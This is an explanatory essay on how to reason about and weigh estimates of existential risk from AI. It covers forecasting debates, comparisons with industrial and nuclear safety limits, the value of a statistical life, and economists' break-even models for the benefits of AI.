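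### Why they want a public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics studying p(doom) or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. They hold governments to a different standard because governments can force people to obey. In their view, a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and change. Such a ban would fall hardest on the people and small firms who rely on those models, and an official would have to explain to them why they should make the sacrifice. Citing a forecaster's 5% estimate wouldn't be enough if the forecaster couldn't explain it either.

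Numerical estimates can also lead officials to believe wrongly that they understand the experts. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. In their view, quantifying experts' vague fears doesn't help, because officials turn the numbers back into vague fears.

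The demand for justification can also apply to the companies building AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the wide spread of predictions shows that "we are clueless". She also says that the people carrying most of the risk aren't making the decisions, and compares AI executives with bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. If a government needs good reasons before it restricts a company, the public might reasonably ask the same of a company before it builds something that its own researchers think could kill them. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is about state power, but states routinely restrict private activities that endanger other people, and the disagreement is about how much proof of danger they need first.

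### Declining to give a number

The first reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that policymakers' decisions imply probabilities even when nobody writes them down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $80 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $80 trillion of damage. In purely financial terms, the rule is worth having if the risk is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $80 trillion is $80 billion. A government that rejects the rule because the probability is unknown has the same policy as one that is confident the risk is below 0.2%.

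It might have other reasons, such as a principle against coercing people on weak evidence. But then it should defend that principle openly, including when the risk turns out to be 5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus and so has an interest in forecasting, asks these critics how large the increase would be and which range they mean. A reader of their essay argued similarly that if the uncertainty is too great to support restrictions, it should also be too great to support a confident claim that restrictions would backfire.

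Hickman unintentionally gives another reason to use numbers. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down America's power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the sceptic raises the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already amounts to a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Nobody could have found this mistake if Hickman had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of giving numbers.

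### Other decisions without precedent

People also use rough probabilities for other events that have no obvious precedent. Hickman describes the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In December 2021 *Foreign Policy* published an article arguing that Russia probably wouldn't attack, and on 9 February Al Jazeera published one headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The Metaculus probability of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Someone deciding whether to move staff out of Kyiv would have been better off with these rough numbers than with the articles.

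Nuclear escalation is harder to forecast because only one war has involved nuclear weapons. James Acton, whom Hickman cites, compares forecasting their use today to predicting a modern American presidential election from only those held before 1804. He still thinks forecasting is worth trying, because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea.

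These examples show that forecasting can be useful without a reference class, but not that anyone can forecast extinction. States have invaded their neighbours many times, and forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor say that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and they support forecasting AI's test results and economic effects.

### When the analysis is wrong

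Doubting an estimate of AI risk is different from having evidence that the risk is small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very low estimates. When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, she has really calculated the chance of disaster if her argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed).

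Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance that her argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times her figure. If the disaster did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that she had made a mistake.

One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often scientists get things wrong. Ord and his colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are obvious. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons,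 and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Their main case is particle accelerators, which some people feared might create matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk from one such scenario below two in a billion per year, using about 30 steps of reasoning. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Other researchers found a gap in the analysis after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but anyone able to do the analysis must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. The corrected estimate was even lower, but this doesn't excuse the original mistake.

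For AI, suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at 0.01%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she has overlooked something important, and that the risk would be 5% if so. Her overall estimate should be

0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 5% ≈ 0.51%,

about fifty times what her argument alone implies. Confident pessimists have to make the same adjustment. With the same doubts, someone whose argument gives 99.99% should come down to about 90%. A person at 10% hardly needs to change, because a small chance of error makes little difference to a number that is already moderate.

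Narayanan and Kapoor object that you can't use a model to estimate how likely that model is to be wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. The 10% and the 5% are therefore guesses too. If I thought the whole idea of AI takeover was confused, I would replace the 5% with 0.1%, and the answer would fall to about 0.02%.

 That is a real weakness, but it leaves the sceptic without a firm reason for 0.01% as well.

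Someone could use the same reasoning to worry about anything, since no argument for the safety of dropping a pencil is certain either. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two worries cancel out. People have, however, described ways AI could destroy the world, though they disagree about how plausible these are.

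### Ranges and precaution

In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist accepts percentages for AI risk as long as everyone understands that they express personal confidence. Someone who finds even a personal percentage too precise can give a range instead, called an imprecise probability.

The range can be defined by the bets a person would accept. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if some event happens. A person might buy it for 1 cent or less and sell it for 10 cents or more, but refuse to trade at any price in between. Her probability for the event is then 1% to 10%. Her refusal may be reasonable, since anyone eager to trade with her at 5 cents may know something she doesn't.

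A range is enough for some decisions. She should support a policy that is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.5%, and oppose one that is worthwhile only above 20%. If the threshold is 5%, her range doesn't settle the question. She could act on 10% to be safe, or on 1% because she thinks restrictions need strong evidence, but either choice adds a value judgement. A range covering all five experts' estimates, from 0.1% to 90%, would settle almost no policy decisions.

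The precautionary approach makes that value judgement in advance. Its mild form holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying sensible protection against harm that could be severe and irreversible. Its strict form requires developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. The approach is attractive for AI because people can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't undo extinction.

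Precaution gives less guidance when restricting AI and not restricting it could both be disastrous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would increase existential risk, a cautious government would have a reason not to restrict it. To decide which danger is greater, the government would have to compare how likely they are, and precaution was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

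Sarma and colleagues suggest a less ambitious approach, borrowed from military planning. Governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September without first agreeing on the odds. They could prepare for several AI futures in the same way and decide now which developments would make them change course, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. This works well for preparations, but it is much less help to a government deciding whether to stop development before any of those things happen.

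### What changes between 1% and 20%

A reader of Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies because, either way, the aim should be to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Whether that's right depends on how much a policy costs and how much of the risk it removes. The table below sets the loss from a catastrophe at 100 units and uses invented costs and effects.

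| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Gain if the risk is 1% | Gain if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and incident reporting | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 | 2 |
| A long halt to frontier development | 4 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 |

Testing is worth its cost at either level of risk, and would be at any level above 0.1%. The same is probably true of safety research, protecting models from theft and planning for emergencies. Narayanan and Kapoor could support many of these measures too, since they favour policies that help even if the existential risk is negligible.

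In this example, the halt becomes worthwhile at a risk of 8%, so it is justified at 20% but not at 1%. Whether to take other expensive or dangerous measures, such as banning open models or threatening force against a country that breaks a treaty, also depends heavily on who is right about the risk. Even the choice of averaging rule can change the decision. The five experts' geometric mean of 7.4% is below the 8% threshold, while their median of 10% and mean of 25.2% are above it.

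The share of the risk that a measure removes can matter just as much. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast gives little information about whether a particular action would change the risk. Even with a 20% risk, the halt would be a mistake if it removed only a tenth of that risk, perhaps because developers elsewhere carried on, since it would gain 2 units and lose 4.

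## Why a risk of a few per cent is argued to be large

A 1% chance of killing everyone is enormous by the standards that governments apply to chemical works, power stations and aircraft, even though a 1% risk was too low to justify the long halt in the earlier example. People who argue that the risk is large usually start with the number of deaths, compare the risk with safety limits in other industries, and then ask how much it would be worth paying to reduce it.

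### Expected deaths

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing everyone means

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million expected deaths,

roughly as many as died in the Second World War. The 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave in the 2022 tournament means 31 million. The AI researchers' 5% would mean 410 million if it were only about extinction. If a fifth of it is for extinction and the rest for disempowerment, the figure falls to 82 million.

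The figure of 82 million deaths is an average over two outcomes, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 99% chance that it doesn't. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, defends using this average with two principles from risk analysis. The first is that a gamble is no better than getting its average result for certain, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. The second is that losing a thousand lives is at least a thousand times as bad as losing one. If both are true, a 1% chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 82 million people.

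Some people will reject the first principle. They might prefer the gamble to 82 million certain deaths because each person has a 1% chance of dying either way, and the gamble will probably leave nobody dead or bereaved. But it could also kill everyone, and people who prefer it still have to explain why anyone should be allowed to take it.

### Limits for other dangers

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial safety in Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the highest tolerable risk for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, when others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE normally rules out anything riskier, whatever its benefits, and considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, as long as the operator reduces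 it as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE has a separate limit for single accidents at large industrial sites. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis, also recommended 1 in 10,000 per year as the upper bound for nuclear power. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), he chose this limit because people normally accept risks of about that size in everyday life. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission later set a much stricter goal. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from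 all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million per year.

Converting the AI estimates into average yearly risks from 2026 to 2100 makes them comparable with these limits.

| Risk or limit | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| AI risk of 5% by 2100 | 1 in 1,400 |
| British limit for an accident killing 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |
| AI risk of 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,400 |
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
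| AI risk of 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 19,000 |
| British level for a broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million |
| American goal for people near a nuclear plant | about 1 in 2 million |

The British limit on risk to a member of the public comes to 0.74% by 2100. A 5% risk is about seven times that limit, a 1% risk is slightly above it, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about half of it. Someone who accepts the limit and agrees with the superforecasters could therefore consistently call the risk to each person tolerable, though HSE would still expect AI companies to keep reducing it.

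In practice, risks are also usually far below these limits. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", because it based them on the activities that are hardest to control. In the late 1990s, for example, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from a gas explosion, fire or poisoning.

Aviation regulators say a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, an aircraft that flew continuously from 2026 to 2100, roughly 650,000 hours, would have a 0.065% chance of such a failure. A 5% extinction risk is 77 times as high. But the standard applies to each type of failure separately, so the total risk to a real aircraft is higher than 0.065%.

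### Why limits tighten when everyone could die at once

A limit on individual risk works best when few people are exposed. If 100 people live beside a chemical works and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by it, one death is expected every century. If everyone on Earth had the same risk, 820,000 deaths would be expected every year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts that a low average risk can be intolerable when added up over a whole population.

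HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, shows how to extend the limit for 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 per year, to larger accidents. An accident that would kill ten times as many people should be ten times as rare. The limit is then 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000. For 8.2 billion deaths, it would be 1 in 820 billion per year.

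Kent gets an even stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste. For events that would typically kill fewer than ten people, the rules required operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million per year. Kent takes five deaths as typical, scales up to a world population of six billion, and concludes that the yearly risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 10^15.

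Nobody designed these rules for human extinction, and HSE warns that its 50-death limit may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. The exact results therefore mean very little. But the scaling only keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so it gives large disasters no extra weight. Regulators have sometimes added such weight, but after research questioned that practice, HSE told its inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

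There are two further reasons to be stricter about extinction. Safety rules usually improve after accidents because investigators find out what went wrong and engineers fix it, which can't happen if nobody survives. Extinction would also prevent any future generations from existing.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of destroying the world comes from the atomic bomb project. By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea, setting off a chain reaction that could burn up the planet.

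In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. According to her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

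There probably was no such calculation. A 1946 report by three of the project's scientists found that the burning air would always lose energy faster than fusion produced it, so the reaction would die out. Kent points out that the report contains no probability and no basis for calculating one. When he asked the physicist Hans Bethe about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had already written in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

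Compton may still have said it. Kent notes that Compton seems never to have corrected Buck, although her article made him look as if he had gambled with the planet. Later writers have also changed the figure. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large.

If Compton did mean his limit of three in a million, he would have refused a higher risk even to get the bomb before Nazi Germany. A 1% risk is more than 3,000 times that limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, which surveys how national security professionals see advanced AI, was inspired by Compton's supposed calculation of a "Compton Constant".

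The bomb scientists' method is a more useful precedent than the number. They identified a specific way the world could end and studied the physics until they could rule it out. AI researchers can't do this yet, because nobody has a theory of advanced AI systems that would show a takeover to be impossible.

### The collider reviews

Physicists had to defend their own estimate of a catastrophic risk around 2000, when some people feared that the Brookhaven accelerator could produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups of physicists reasoned that similar collisions happen naturally in space, and that if they were dangerous, the Moon would not have survived and astronomers would see far more exploding stars.

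One group concluded that the risk over the accelerator's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, even a risk that small allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit was 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of its paper, that group had put the limit at 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew this reassurance after Kent criticised it.

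The first group also wrote that the accelerator could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were at their own upper limit, the accelerator would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

Kent thinks the American government obviously wouldn't have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, a member of the first group who also led a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to decide when a small chance of killing everyone is small enough, and Kent found none in the reviews.

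The collider figures were upper limits, and the physicists thought the true risk was zero. They had strong theoretical grounds, but theories can be incomplete. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. The AI figures are best estimates, so the true risk could be higher or lower. A best estimate of 1% is 500,000 times the 1 in 50 million that Kent considered too high even as an upper limit.

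Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, has proposed limiting the extinction risk from AI to 1 in 100 million per year. By the figure Kent cites, that is about as likely as a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, and it equals 82 expected deaths per year. Converted to a yearly rate, a 5% risk by 2100 is about 69,000 times Russell's limit. Even the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate is about 1,600 times the limit.

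Almost nobody who has given a probability thinks AI meets Russell's limit. A company would also find it very hard to show that its AI did, because its safety argument would need to have less than a 1 in 100 million chance of containing a fatal mistake. The limit would therefore probably prohibit the most advanced systems until people understood them far better. Its supporters would accept that, but people who expect large benefits from AI would see it as a reason to reject the limit. Kent faced a similar complaint that such strict limits on colliders would make progress impossible. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that some interesting experiments might have to wait.

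### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

Governments regularly put a price on small risks of death. The value of a statistical life is the amount people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by that risk. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay for dangerous work. If workers want $1,300 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $13 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that America's Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021. Inflation and rising incomes have since raised the figure to around $13 million.

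About 340 million people live in the United States, so a 1% risk of killing them all is worth

0.01 × 340 million × $13 million ≈ $44 trillion,

or about one and a half times what the country produces in a year.

Americans couldn't pay $44 trillion, which comes to $130,000 each. Someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have 100 times as much to spend on avoiding a risk 100 times as large. The figure shows how large the loss is on the government's usual scale. A budget also has to account for what people can afford and how much safety the money would buy.

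In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high.

In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output on reducing the risk every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years' output, and it leaves a risk of

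0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^1.58 ≈ 0.67%.

So in this example it is worth giving up almost a sixth of the economy for a decade to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output per year across the runs. In about 65% of runs it was at least 1% of output, which for the United States is nearly $300 billion per year. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

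In a third of the original runs, however, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, spending stops being worthwhile if the risk over the decade is below roughly 0.25% to 0.33%. People who agree with the sceptical forecasters could therefore accept Jones's method and still oppose the spending.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how much spending on safety research lowers the chance of extinction, which nobody has measured. Jones deals with this by trying many possible values, but his average still depends on which values he considered equally likely. He also assumes that AI will be developed whatever happens, so his results are about how much to spend on safety and don't show whether anyone should build it.

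### A package for the American government

Shulman and Thornley take the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use and apply them to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For AI they use an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, or 10% overall. Combining this with 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

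They then consider a set of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including vaccine research, better laboratory security, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that these would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at a low value of $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% per year to $646 billion, because the benefits might not come until the end of the decade. Under assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

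This is a good argument for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general, but little of it is specific to AI. In Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs, AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of about $320 billion, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On their cautious figures, $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. That seems a modest target for a decade of research, but whether research would achieve it is a judgement that nobody can test directly, as is the 0.1-point reduction for the whole package.

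About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so a voter who cares nothing about future generations or foreigners still has a reason to support the package.

### Future generations

Some philosophers argue that most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. Nick Bostrom argues that humanity could produce at least 10^16 more lives if it survives for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Ord similarly argues that an existential catastrophe would be so bad because it would destroy humanity's entire long-term potential. Kent roughly estimates that there could be 10^17 future lives, assuming ten billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years, over the next billion years.

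Whether the lives of future generations should count is a moral question. Kent asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die and the survivors to rebuild. People who say yes must care a great deal about future generations, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. But he admits that it is hard to say who loses if those generations never exist. British rules on nuclear waste protect people in the distant future as well as people alive today, but a duty not to harm people who will exist is easier to accept than a duty to make sure that people exist at all.

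Shulman and Thornley object that if extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives, the argument implies that a government should impose extreme hardship on people today to make extinction very slightly less likely. Few voters would accept this, so Shulman and Thornley think a democracy shouldn't base its policy on the argument, even though they want much more spending on reducing the same risks.

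The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which applies even if future lives count fully. People who say that extinction is likely this century often assume that humanity will last for a very long time if it survives. But if the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last very long even if it survives this one.

Suppose the risk is 10% in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect to last ten centuries in total, counting this one. Removing this century's risk therefore gains

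0.10 × 10 = 1 century.

If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity's expected future is 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 0.01 × 100, or one century. A higher risk makes the danger more urgent but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel out.

The benefit becomes astronomical only if the risk falls sharply after this century and stays low. Many people who worry about AI expect this, because they think safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. That prediction may be right, but it needs its own evidence. If the risk stays at even 1% per century, Kent's 10^17 future lives shrink to about 10^12.

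Future people still count for a lot if Thorstad is right. One extra century with ten billion people in it is worth more than 100 times the 82 million expected deaths among people alive today. Thorstad's argument also doesn't weaken the case based on present lives, which is probably the better one for politics because it needs fewer assumptions.

### Weak points in the comparisons

Comparing AI with regulated industries is awkward because the numbers come from different kinds of evidence. HSE could count deaths from gas, and engineers can test aircraft parts until they fail, but the AI figures are opinions about something that has never happened. The claim that AI is seven times over the British limit is therefore only as reliable as the 5% estimate behind it.

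Regulators take account of dangers that are hard to measure. When the probability of harm is very uncertain, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows officials to give more weight to how bad the consequences would be. In 1967 Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, because exposure to it was so difficult to control. But scientists already knew that the chemical was dangerous, whereas the danger from AI is itself in dispute.

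Safety limits also normally apply to a particular system with a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI used by armies or in power grids to meet the established limits, and they criticise AI companies for replacing those limits with looser standards of their own. But they regard existential risk as speculative, and argue that talk of it and of an arms race has helped the companies replace the limits. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure the risks and leave others to decide which ones to accept, a view that is compatible with counting extinction among the risks.

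AI might also make other disasters less likely. HSE says the same about electricity, which kills a few people every year but saves many more through heating, lighting and medical equipment. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the combined risk from pandemics and nuclear war is about 8% over the next century. If AI added a 1% risk, it would only have to prevent about an eighth of those catastrophes to offset it. If it added 10%, the added risk would outweigh the benefit even if AI prevented all of them. AI could also make both dangers worse, for example by helping someone to design a virus.

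People often compare building advanced AI to boarding an aircraft that has a one in ten chance of crashing. Hardly anyone would board it, but the comparison leaves out what the passengers would gain from the flight. Most travellers would lose only a holiday by staying at home, but a passenger with a fatal illness might accept a very dangerous flight to reach the only cure. Some supporters of AI think humanity is in a similar position, because everyone alive will otherwise eventually die. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone else to a risk they did not choose.

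Kent faced the same objection about benefits in the collider debate, and replied that benefits can justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible. HSE is stricter about risks above its upper limit, and would allow an activity to continue only for exceptional reasons. Whether the possible benefits of AI are exceptional enough depends on how large they are and who would receive them.

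## How much risk the benefits of AI could justify

AI might cure most diseases and make everyone several times richer, and nobody designed the safety limits for factories and aircraft with such large benefits in mind. To weigh these benefits against the danger, economists calculate a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected benefits of AI equal the expected loss. If the real risk is lower, the gamble is worth taking on average.

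### A single gamble

Suppose humanity must choose once between building advanced AI and never building it. Call the value of the future V(with) if AI goes well and V(without) if nobody builds it, and count extinction as zero. If *p* is the probability of extinction, building AI is worth the risk when

(1 − *p*) × V(with) ≥ V(without).

The break-even risk is therefore

*p*\* = 1 − V(without)/V(with).

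If AI would double the value of the future, *p*\* is 50%. If it would add a tenth, *p*\* is about 9%.

The hard part is deciding how much better a richer life is. Most people gain less from an extra $1,000 when they already have a lot. Economists use a number called the curvature of utility to measure how quickly this gain shrinks. With a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much.

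We also need to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and wellbeing is 6, wellbeing at consumption *c* is 6 + ln *c* with logarithmic utility, 7 − 1/*c* with a curvature of 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) with a curvature of 3. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten.

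| Curvature | Wellbeing after a tenfold gain | Break-even risk | Break-even risk if remaining life also doubles | Break-even risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.30 | 28% | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 57% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 54% | 8% |

These figures are illustrations computed here from an invented gain, but they show why people with the same p(doom) can disagree so strongly about building AI. With a curvature of 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so someone already at 6 can gain at most one point but could lose six. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in wealth could justify almost any risk.

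Longer life changes the result much more than wealth does because it adds whole years, each worth nearly 7, while wealth only slightly improves the years people already have.

The formula treats every catastrophe as extinction, although p(doom) usually includes permanent disempowerment. If people survived under AI control with half of today's wellbeing, the break-even risk for a tenfold gain at a curvature of 2 would rise from 13% to 23%. If their lives were worse than death, the break-even risk would fall below 13%.

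### Jones's growth model

Jones (2023) works through two versions of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In the first, society decides how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth starting. As people get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

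With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold in that time, but humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. With a curvature of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, and they shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and the model mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to them.

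In his second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which he calls a singularity. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
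|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption is 7.1%, about half the 14% in the single gamble. It is lower because Jones expects people to keep getting richer without AI, so they would lose less by refusing it.

Many estimates of AI risk fall within the range of Jones's results. AI researchers' median estimate in 2023 was 5%, which is far below his 35%, almost equal to his 4.9% and well above his 1.9%. For someone who accepts that median and expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives, the decision depends on the curvature of people's utility, which economists haven't settled. Jones prefers a curvature above 1, partly because a curvature of 1 or less implies that people should accept any risk short of certain death for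 infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people already are. Under the single-gamble formula with a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 26% risk for a tenfold gain, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6.5%. Poorer people therefore have more reason to gamble, if the gains reach them.

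### Why Growiec and Prettner are more cautious

Growiec and Prettner find that a benevolent planner choosing on humanity's behalf would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI. If she couldn't reduce the risk to zero, she might prefer not to develop the technology at all. The second finding changes only if wellbeing has no ceiling, and even then she would pay a lot for safety.

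They get this result even though they expect AI to bring much faster growth than Jones does, perhaps approaching 20% to 30% a year. They test curvatures from 0.7 to 2 and prefer values above 1, at which even enormous wealth adds only limited wellbeing. Jones is cautious at those values too, unless AI also lengthens lives. The economists' welfare formula includes consumption and the survival of humanity but omits longer individual lives, the benefit that raises Jones's limits most.

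They also disagree with the assumption in Jones's model that humanity is safe from AI once it survives the launch. In their model, even an AI system that begins with good goals may cause a catastrophe later. Even a small continuing risk can cancel the benefits. If people discount the future by 2% a year, a permanent extinction risk of 0.3% a year is as bad as a one-time risk of 13%, enough to use up the break-even risk for a tenfold gain at a curvature of 2.

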